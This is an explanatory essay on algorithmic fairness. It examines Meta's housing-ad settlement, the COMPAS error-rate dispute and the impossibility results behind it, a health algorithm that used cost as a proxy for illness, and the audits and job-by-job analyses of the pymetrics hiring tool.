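One step in the method makes these results look a little better than they should. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the advertisements run with the system on, and those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But advertisements for golf and for a hair product associated with black women would not normally reach similar audiences, so the system almost certainly had some effect.

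But with the system on, each advertisement reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement, which philosophers call levelling down. The variance can be zero even if few people see an advertisement for a flat, as long as Black and white users are equally likely to miss it.

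Imana and colleagues found two further gaps in the settlement:

- It counts showings instead of people. If Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and men and women are equally eligible, the variance is zero.
- It counts advertisements instead of their audiences. Meta can leave 19% of the larger advertisements above the 10% limit for race. If those were the most widely shown, they could account for 79% of all showings, according to an estimate based on political advertisements. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, only that the targets would allow it.

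Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, without agreeing to any public target for them. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, black users received 43–44% of its showings, close to their estimated 42% share of the eligible audience. With a job or credit label, they received 55–60%, not much below the 60–65% without any label. The test is only suggestive because it used one advertisement and three audiences, but it fits the idea that Meta worked harder where it had a binding target.

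Advertisers can instead split their budget into separate campaigns for each group. Imana and colleagues found that this reached more people in every group than Meta's system, at a lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a version on Google with a state agency that wanted equal numbers of men and women to see its advertisements for small-business support. Google doesn't let advertisers target users whose sex it can't infer, so the researchers designed their split to include those users. This split reduced the skew at a lower cost than narrower targeting. For housing advertisements, a platform would probably have to do the splitting, because dividing people by group would be risky for a landlord and American advertisers generally can't target these advertisements by sex.

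In a paper published in June 2026, Corpus and Koenecke described Meta's system as still operating. The court's supervision was due to end on June 27, and there doesn't seem to be a public account of whether Meta kept the system after that. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest from late 2024. Another settlement like this one may be hard to get from the present department, which has turned against liability for unequal effects in employment law.

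### Four conditions

The cases differ in whether anyone measured the outcome, who checked it, what the consequences of failure were, and whether people already knew the right thing to do.

| Case | Outcome measured | Who checked | Cost of failure | Right action known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Deaths and complications | Trained data collectors and researchers | Harm to the team's own patients | Mostly |
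| Ontario | Ministry published checklist use; researchers later counted deaths and complications | Hospitals reported their own use | A poor published compliance figure | Mostly |
| Diversity in management | Share of each group in management | A responsible person or committee, and regulators for federal contractors | For contractors, possible trouble with the government | No |
| Face analysis | Errors by sex and skin type | Outside researchers | Bad publicity | The goal was clear, the repair was up to each company |
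| Meta | Variance in who saw an advertisement | A reviewer paid by Meta, with a court above it | A return to court | The target was clear, the method was up to Meta |

Ontario had the same well-understood steps as the eight hospitals, so knowing the right steps wasn't enough. The employers and technology companies had no agreed list of steps, but each could measure progress with a number. A checklist suits problems like surgery, where the steps are known. For problems like the employers' and technology companies', it makes more sense to set a target, make someone responsible for reaching it and leave the method open.

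Heavy penalties played little part in these improvements. Meta's fine was trivial for a company of its size, and the eight hospitals faced no penalty. But improving cost these organisations little or was in their interest. Surgeons don't profit from infections, a software company wants its product to be accurate, and Meta passed much of the cost to advertisers. A landlord with forty applicants loses nothing by refusing a reliable one, so a housing rule would probably need a larger penalty to have the same effect.

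There are only five of these cases, and they are well known partly because something improved. Each had several favourable conditions at once, so nobody can say which condition contributed most, or whether an organisation could succeed without one of them.

### What carries over to AI

A checklist is likely to help with tasks that few people would dispute but a tired engineer can forget, especially if somebody first shows the team how often it gets them wrong. These tasks are similar to counting sponges in surgery. The vendor of a tenant score, for example, should remove dismissed eviction cases, record which version is in use and check that the program doesn't confuse two people with the same name. A checklist is less likely to help a team decide how many reliable tenants it may refuse to avoid one bad debt.

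The outcomes of AI decisions are also harder to see than those of surgery. A surgical infection usually appears within weeks, but a company that refuses a loan applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. Someone has to look for such errors, as researchers did with a health-care algorithm that treated past spending as a measure of illness.

In one respect, software is easier to test than surgery. Haynes and colleagues thought they couldn't randomly assign the checklist to some operating rooms because staff would carry its habits into the others. A software vendor can run two versions of a score side by side, and Imana and colleagues ran a similar comparison from outside for $20 an advertisement. The shortage of good experiments on responsible AI is therefore partly a choice.

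The employment research applies best to the question of who should be in charge. Many companies now employ responsible AI specialists, but these specialists often have to fit their work around a product team's schedule, with little authority, few resources and little access to top management. Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company produces the score and another uses it. The vendor could be held responsible for how many reliable payers its tool rejects, and the landlord for who gets the flats. Researchers could study employers over three decades because the government required employers to report on their workforce every year. Landlords would need a similar reporting duty before anyone could study outcomes for tenants in this way.

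Meta's settlement comes closest to what an AI regulator might want, because it set a limit on a live system's results and required regular measurements. But the measurements covered only who saw an advertisement, and a woman who sees one because Meta raised the landlord's bid may still score 43 when she applies for the flat.

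## Why passing a fairness test does not settle whether a system is just

Meta's settlement specified which measure its housing advertisements had to satisfy. Most organisations have to choose a measure themselves, and the same tool can pass one reasonable measure and fail another. A tool can also pass a fairness test while predicting the wrong thing.

### Two verdicts on one score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates a score from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about matters such as past arrests, work, housing and drug use. The questionnaire doesn't ask about race.

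In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated risk scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials use them to help decide whether to hold someone in jail until trial. One woman scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bike and scooter. Her record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and she did not reoffend. A man with two armed robberies on his record scored 3 and later committed grand theft.

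To find out whether such mistakes followed a racial pattern, reporters checked what defendants did in the two years after they got their scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, treating a score of 5 or more as a flag. They produce these percentages:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
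| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. It also objected to counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the gap was wider when only scores of 8 or more counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to have been flagged.

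### Why the error rates had to differ

Both sides had calculated their preferred measure correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both, because the measures are linked by an identity:

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols stand for the following, calculated separately for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who have the predicted trait (here, a new arrest).
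- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the trait.
- FNR is the false negative rate. Among people who have the trait, it is the share whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the trait whom the tool wrongly flags.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

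| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total (so that 70% of flags are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 0.30 | 90 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.13 |

The identity gives the same false positive rates. The rate is 1 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 0.7 = 0.30 for group A and (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 0.7 ≈ 0.13 for group B. The tool flags more people in group A because more of them will reoffend. This produces more false positives in group A, which also has fewer people who will not reoffend, so a larger share of those people are wrongly flagged.

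The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a designer who wants equal false positive rates must give up something else. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.13 while keeping flags equally reliable would raise its false negative rate from 0.3 to 0.7, so the tool would miss 350 reoffenders instead of 150. Chouldechova found that COMPAS would need a false negative rate of about 0.7 for Black defendants to bring their false positive rate down to that of white defendants.

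Alternatively, the designer could let flags be correct more often in one group than in the other. With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups, 78% of flags would be correct in group A and 60% in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases. The designer could do this by setting a different cut-off for each group, but then a court might treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

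For COMPAS, most of the gap in false positive rates came from the difference in base rates. If its PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants had been the same as for white defendants, the identity would still give a false positive rate of 38%, against 23% for white defendants. The observed gap still has consequences, whatever its cause. If every flag added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants.

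The mathematical conflict between fairness measures depends on which ones a designer wants to satisfy. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, show that equal error rates are compatible with a weaker requirement for scores than the usual one. Someone would still have to argue that the weaker requirement is enough.

### A box marked "test for bias"

Suppose a court's checklist for new software includes the item "Test for bias. Sign and date." Two engineers could both test for bias as instructed and disagree about whether to sign. One calculates that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest, decides the figures are close enough, and signs. The other compares the false positive rates, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and refuses to sign.

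A third engineer might apply the method of New York's hiring audits to COMPAS, counting a low score as being selected. COMPAS gave low scores to 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants, an impact ratio of 0.63, which is well below the four-fifths threshold. But Chouldechova finds it hard to see why the groups should get low scores at equal rates when they reoffend at different rates.

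An engineer testing a system for fairness has to choose a measure, and *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness. The engineer also has to decide which groups to compare. According to ProPublica, 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A test that compared only racial groups would miss that a high score exaggerated the danger from women.

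The court could write a better checklist item, such as "Report the false positive rate by race and by sex, and explain any gap of more than five points." That would stop engineers from picking whichever measure makes the system look best. But the court would then have decided that false positives matter most and that gaps of five points or less need no explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether a gap in error rates is unfair at all.

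### Coins in two rooms

Hedden argues that a perfectly fair tool can have unequal error rates even when the base rates are equal. Imagine that everyone gets a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to room A or room B at random. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

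| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Correct when predicting heads | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

The program ignores which room people are in, and no other program could be expected to predict better. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even. Hedden concludes that fairness requires neither equal error rates nor predictive parity, which Northpointe relied on.

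Hedden's argument rules out all but one of the eleven measures, calibration within groups. This measure requires that among people with a given score, the same share of each group turns out to have the trait, and that this share matches the score. A person with a score of 0.6 has a 60% chance of heads in either room. Otherwise, someone would need to know the person's room to interpret the score. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in a looser sense, since Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again.

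Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a test of fairness. The earlier tenant-scoring example shows one weakness of that test. The tool refused 44 of the 80 women who would have paid reliably (55%), compared with 40% of such men. If 40 more women with perfect credit applied and the tool accepted them all, the women's rate would fall to 44 ÷ 120, or 37%. The tool would appear to favour women, but it would still have refused the same 44 women.

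### Why people are not coins

Hedden acknowledges that race is not like being in room A. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and the room has no effect on their coins. But the example is a fair case with unequal error rates, and one such case is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require equal rates. The example is much weaker evidence about a particular tool used on real people.

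The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several replies that start from this difference. One is that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a lender can't tell those who would repay a loan from those who wouldn't. Suppose reliable women look like risky tenants because their past leases were in their husbands' names. As with room B, their error rate would be high because the evidence about them is poor, but in their case an unequal social arrangement made it poor.

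Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the designer could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others. On that view, the vendor of the tenant score should ask applicants for bank records showing who paid the rent before it claims that the accuracy gap is unavoidable. This seems right for the tenant score because the vendor can get better evidence, whereas in the coin example nobody can learn more about a coin than what is on its label.

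In another reply, *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) denies that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. Everyone belongs to many groups, and unless a tool is perfectly accurate, it can't be calibrated for all of them. In COMPAS, for example, a high score means something different for women than for men. A judge who hears that it "means the same" for Black and white defendants may not realise this.

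According to a further reply, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden is right that the measures he rejects aren't necessary for every system, but his reasoning doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today, some of which may still need to satisfy those measures.

Hedden's conclusion allows that a gap in error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. For example, the gap might lead an auditor to discover that a tool uses postcodes as a substitute for race. A fair prediction can also be part of an unjust system. In that case Hedden, much like Green, suggests changing how people act on the prediction, or the social conditions behind it.

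### What the measurements leave out

Northpointe and ProPublica could agree on every number in the COMPAS table and still disagree about fairness. Northpointe considers a score fair if it is equally good evidence about everyone. ProPublica wants harmless people to face the same risk of jail whether they are Black or white. More data would make the percentages more precise, but it would not settle which of these standards matters more.

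Whether a system is just also depends on how its scores are used. A court could use COMPAS to decide who gets help with housing or drug treatment instead of who stays in jail. A false positive would then give somebody help they didn't strictly need. Few Black defendants would object to having a higher false positive rate in that case, even though the error rates would be the same as before.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they hadn't committed, based on a score that was hard to understand or challenge. Some people think the state is justified in doing this to protect the public, while others think it fails to respect defendants as responsible people. Comparing racial groups can't settle that disagreement, because the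 objection applies to jailing anyone this way. Narayanan therefore argues that fairness measures should be used as diagnostics that can alert people to a problem, never as constraints that a system must satisfy.

Other kinds of research can help decide whether detention is justified. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail, for various crimes and jail terms. The answers suggested that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous. A court that accepted this would have a reason to stop using scores to detain people, whatever the error rates. Critics could dispute the survey's method or deny that people's preferences should decide the matter, but they would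 then be arguing about whether to detain people rather than about error rates.

### When the prediction is the wrong one

Another weakness of the COMPAS figures is that they record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly reflect policing. A score could then be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate the danger from Black defendants.

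Researchers have studied this kind of error more closely in health care. American health systems use commercial algorithms on millions of patients to find those with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a typical one. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

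Health spending is a poor measure of medical need when some sick people get less care than others. Suppose two patients have equally serious diabetes and heart disease, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will give the second patient a lower score. In the United States, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

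A standard fairness test would have missed this bias. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs, so the score was well calibrated by race for predicting cost. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the score with signs of patients' actual health, such as uncontrolled illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had an equal chance of selection, Black patients' share of those selected for extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation does not show how many patients later received help.

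The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own national data. Together they tested a fairly simple change, keeping the model's data and method but having it predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone. This reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show how many more patients got help.

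The repair was possible partly because everyone already agreed that the programme was for sick people. Other targets are harder to replace. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and an investigation found that these areas covered white residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. Narayanan points out that Amazon really did want to minimise cost. A better measure of cost would not have fixed the disparity, so the argument has to be about how much a company should spend to avoid adding to past injustice. The letting company is in a similar position, because it really does want to predict who will pay the rent.

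### Which question would have caught it

Several common checklist items would not have revealed the problem with the health score. An engineer could have confirmed that the cost data were accurate and complete, that the model didn't use race, and that its predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. All of these checks concern how well the model predicted cost.

The most useful question comes from Ragnedda and Ruiu's proposed power test, which would require an audit to name any proxies, the measures that stand in for what an organisation cares about, and explain why each one represents the underlying goal. They think this would have made it impossible to treat the choice of cost as a minor modelling decision. That is too optimistic. A busy engineer could write "sicker patients need more treatment, which costs more" and move on, because the explanation sounds sensible and is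 true of many patients.

A stronger item would require evidence: "State what the system predicts and what it is for. If these differ, compare people from different groups who have the same score, using a direct measure of what the system is for." For the health score, an engineer would have had to compare how ill the patients were, as the researchers did. For the tenant score, she would have to compare court filings with unpaid rent, and would probably discover the dismissed cases. But the item is much easier to write now that people know about the health score.

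Someone with some knowledge of American health care but no familiarity with fairness measures could have reached the same question by reasoning from principles. If she believed that extra care should go to the patients who need it most, she would ask how the score measures need. On learning that it uses cost, she might think of patients who go without treatment because they can't get it, and ask whether they were more likely to be Black.

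Principles probably would not have caught the problem sooner. Medicine had taught justice as a principle for decades, and health systems still used algorithms of this kind for millions of patients. Perhaps the doctors who cared most about justice never learned what the software predicted, and the people who bought it never asked them. A required question about proxies could have alerted them to what it predicted before the purchase. They would still have needed the patients' records to learn that the bias more than halved the number of Black patients selected.

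## A hiring tool that passed its audit and still disadvantaged applicants

The American start-up pymetrics, whose software screens job applicants, paid academics to examine its product. The company had a rule that no employer could use a model until it had passed a test for bias. The academics reported in 2021 that the company tested its models as it said it did. Five years later, other researchers went through the company's records job by job. In about a tenth of the jobs they could check, the software had recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-recommended group.

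### Games, top performers and a test before release

Employers that used pymetrics sent their applicants to play at least twelve short online games adapted from psychological studies. Nobody could win or lose. The software recorded how people played, as a measure of traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company turned this into a recommendation:

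1. The employer chose its best performers in the job, typically 50 to 100 people, and they played the games.
2. pymetrics trained a model to distinguish them from a sample of other players in its database.
3. It ran the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their sex and race, with each group equally represented.
4. It calculated the impact ratio of the lowest-passing group. If that was below 0.8, a data scientist looked for a different combination of game measurements that would pass. If there wasn't one, pymetrics released no model.
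5. Applicants played the games, and the model sorted them into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended". The usual cut-offs were the 70th and 50th percentiles, and pymetrics tested for bias at both.

The models could favour one group even though they never received anyone's race or sex, because groups played the games differently. In the data from one job, 19 of the 64 game measurements differed significantly between men and women on one statistical test, and 30 on another. A model that relied heavily on those measurements would recommend one sex more often, and the fourth step was meant to detect this. pymetrics (2023) told customers that it "proactively" removed bias from each of its algorithms.

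The method assumes that people who play like an employer's current top performers will be good at the job. The bias test doesn't check that assumption.

### What the auditors checked

In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University in Boston set out to answer five questions by examining the company's source code, the files its data scientists had produced for seven clients, and the full data for one of those jobs.

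| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex to make predictions? | No, only the bias test uses them |
| Could an employer get a biased model released by supplying misleading data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Do safeguards stop staff from releasing a biased model? | Reasonably well |
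| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing game results undermine the test? | It affects some groups more than others, but not enough to change the outcome |

The staff safeguard at pymetrics was a thorough checklist. A data scientist had to answer more than 100 questions, copy in the pass rates and explain in writing any departure from the usual method. A second data scientist then reviewed it all. The software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading the model anyway. The company could have automated much of the process but chose not to, so that people would have to justify their work.

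The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit had some large exclusions. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They also didn't investigate whether the games predict job performance. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, explained in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that he wasn't a cognitive scientist and didn't feel qualified to judge that.

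The most important thing the audit left out was the company's yearly re-testing of models on actual applicants. A model can pass when tested on the bias group but fail on real applicants, because the bias group consists of people who applied for other jobs at other companies. The auditors recognized this risk but couldn't determine how well the group represented future applicants. They considered re-testing a reasonable remedy because pymetrics said it replaced any model that failed, but they did not verify that it did so.

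### Who paid, and who objected

Under the contract that Northeastern University signed, pymetrics paid $104,465 for the audit before it saw the findings, so it couldn't withhold money over a bad result. It had 30 days to review the report and could ask the auditors to mention any problems it had fixed, but it couldn't edit the results. The auditors kept their tests secret until they had finished. They decided against working for free because only well-funded auditors could follow that precedent. Wilson also put the contract, the budget and the team's own report online, which is more than most auditors do.

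In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) nevertheless used the published paper as their main example of research with a conflict of interest. They objected to the company's funding, to the scope it had agreed with the auditors, and to the fact that four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. They compared the audit with drug trials, where company-funded research tends to favour the sponsor even when the methods are rigorous. One reason is that companies can influence which studies get published.

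The academic auditors say that the company's employees didn't alter the methods or results, and nothing published since suggests that the audit's five answers were wrong. The comparison with drug trials is more useful for the questions the audit didn't ask. Some of the exclusions had respectable reasons. For example, the auditors say the relevant regulators didn't recognise combinations of race and sex, and that choosing a less accurate model to be fairer to those groups could have led to a legal dispute. But a company that helps set the scope of its own audit can pass one that leaves out its weakest point, even if nobody intends that.

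### How two jobs can hide each other's results

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at three American universities, covers 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily. Its models assessed every application and recommended about 58%. The researchers treat the rest as rejections because the average position had 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read.

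Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% of those from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of those from Asian applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, which passes easily. pymetrics's own researchers had published a similar finding. But these figures combine 1,746 positions, which can hide a large gap, as a made-up example with two jobs shows.

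| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.89 |

In job 1, applicants from group X are half as likely to succeed as those from group Y. Group X does better in job 2, which raises the ratio across both jobs to 0.89, but that doesn't help anyone in group X who applied only for job 1. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance.

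Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose job 1 selects 20% of each group and job 2 selects 60% of each. If 80 members of X and 20 of Y apply for job 1, and 20 of X and 80 of Y apply for job 2, the tool selects 28 of 100 applicants from X and 52 of 100 from Y. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although each job treats the two groups identically. Checking each job separately is therefore more accurate, because it can rule out apparent bias as well as reveal hidden bias.

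### What the job-by-job figures showed

The researchers counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They also applied a standard correction for testing hundreds of positions, because some gaps will look significant by chance.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
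| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row is a better guide to the harm than the third. The software recommended many people even for the affected positions, so the third row doesn't mean that it wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The shortfall in the last row equals about 7% of all applications from Black applicants in the analysis and 4% of those from Asian applicants. In the affected positions, the average shortfall for Black applicants was 29 percentage points (11,513 divided by their 39,986 applications to those positions).

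Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same method found adverse impact against white applicants in only four of 877 positions. However, about 60% of applicants didn't state their race. The researchers think this makes their totals too low, since they couldn't count those people or test positions with too little data, but the missing answers could have moved the ratio for a particular job in either direction. They also applied an American rule to applicants around the world, and more than half of the applicants gave no country. Even in the United States, adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a test that is relevant to the job.

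The company doesn't seem to have answered publicly. Its owner, Harver, didn't respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, told Marketplace in *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* that the company actively tries to eliminate bias, so bad faith looks like a poor explanation. The company's test may have prevented worse results, since it blocked models that failed on the bias group, but there is no comparison with similar untested models.

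### Two passes and a different answer

The study's project page suggests that earlier research found little adverse impact because it pooled the vendor's data. That explanation fits pymetrics's own analysis but not the Northeastern audit, which examined a test that pymetrics ran on each model separately. That test's weakness was that it used earlier players instead of the job's real applicants.

Pymetrics commissioned a later audit to meet New York City's Local Law 144. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gave an overall verdict of "PASS", but its weakness was that it combined all the models in use during 2022.

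| Test | Used the job's real applicants | Kept jobs separate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's test before release, checked by Wilson and colleagues | No | Yes | Released models should all reach 0.8 |
| BABL AI, 2022 data | Yes | No | About 0.92 for both Black and Asian applicants |
| *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2018–2022 data | Yes | Yes | Adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions |

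BABL AI's summary left out 200,486 applicants whose sex and race were unknown. It also gives inconsistent counts of men. One table lists 197,821, but the men in another table, which combines race and sex, add up to 237,416. The first table probably has the rows for men and women swapped. Correcting this wouldn't change the verdict, but an auditor is supposed to check the figures before signing.

pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a guide for applicants, reports a newer BABL AI audit of results from 2024. All the published ratios are above 0.9, and Black applicants have the highest selection rate of the larger racial groups. The tool may have improved, or Black applicants may have applied for different jobs. The pooled figures can't show which. The guide tells applicants that the tools are "fair and unbiased", while the audit report attached to it says that the audit did not certify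 the model as "bias-free".

None of this explains why models that had passed before release later failed. Real applicants may have played differently from the bias group, or some employers may have asked for a customised process. The yearly re-testing may have missed the failures, or caught them only after thousands of people had applied. The published results don't include how long any failing model stayed in use.

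### Rejected by every employer

Creel and her colleagues also wanted to know whether relying on one vendor meant that the same individuals kept being turned down. Some repeated rejection is bound to happen by chance. If three employers reject 40%, 50% and 30% of applicants and decide independently, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6% of people who apply to all three will get nothing. In general, if *s* is a position's selection rate, the expected share is

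(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

for someone who applies to *k* positions. The researchers calculated this for the positions that each person had applied to, averaged the results and compared them with what had happened.

People were rejected for every position they applied to more often than chance would predict, however many applications they made. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% expected by chance if each position had rejected the average 42%. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none, but that is only about 20 of 522 people, and 84% of all applicants applied only once.

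For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics comes from relying on a single vendor.

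That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ, so ten employers with nothing in common might all reject the same unsuitable person. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. A fairer comparison would follow the same real people through employers that used different vendors.

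The evidence about how the shared system works is firmer. pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so if someone played badly because she was ill, every client she applied to in that time would assess her on that result. Employers also shared 42 of the models, so an applicant to two employers using the same model would get the same score from both.

The researchers then asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, as if each person had applied for every job, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone passed at least 52 models, so even people rejected everywhere they had applied would have been recommended for other jobs. But a recommendation for a job in another country or profession may be useless to them. When the simulation included only jobs that shared applicants with those a person had actually applied for,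 people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

A similar complaint has reached the courts. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports a job seeker's allegation that a different vendor's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

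Repeated rejection is less serious if the games predict job performance, because the software is then at least judging applicants consistently on something relevant. Otherwise, applicants of any race are losing one job after another because of how they played a game. Neither the auditors nor the researchers tested whether the games predict performance. The auditors saw confidential results from the company's own studies and urged it to publish them.

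### A failed audit or a badly specified one

The Northeastern auditors answered their questions carefully, and the later findings don't contradict their answers. But the questions were too narrow, and choosing them is part of auditing. An employer who hears that a tool "passed" is unlikely to read the list of what the audit excluded. New York's audits have a similar weakness. The city's guidance appears to let auditors combine data from different jobs and employers, so an auditor can follow it correctly and still miss the problem.

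A better audit of pymetrics would have used the results of real applicants and kept each job separate. However, jobs with few applicants don't provide enough data, and more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little to test results for Black applicants. The federal guidelines, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), offer a sensible solution. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, an investigator may consider results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. An auditor could therefore combine three years of applications for one job, or applications for several nearly identical jobs, without pooling jobs as different as warehouse worker and financial analyst.

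It would also have covered combinations of race and sex. In the researchers' data, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35% for Black men. Both shares are higher than the 26% for all Black applicants, partly because combining race and sex creates more groups, and each group is compared with the most successful one. The auditor should also report how much the missing answers about race could change each ratio, as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's audits.

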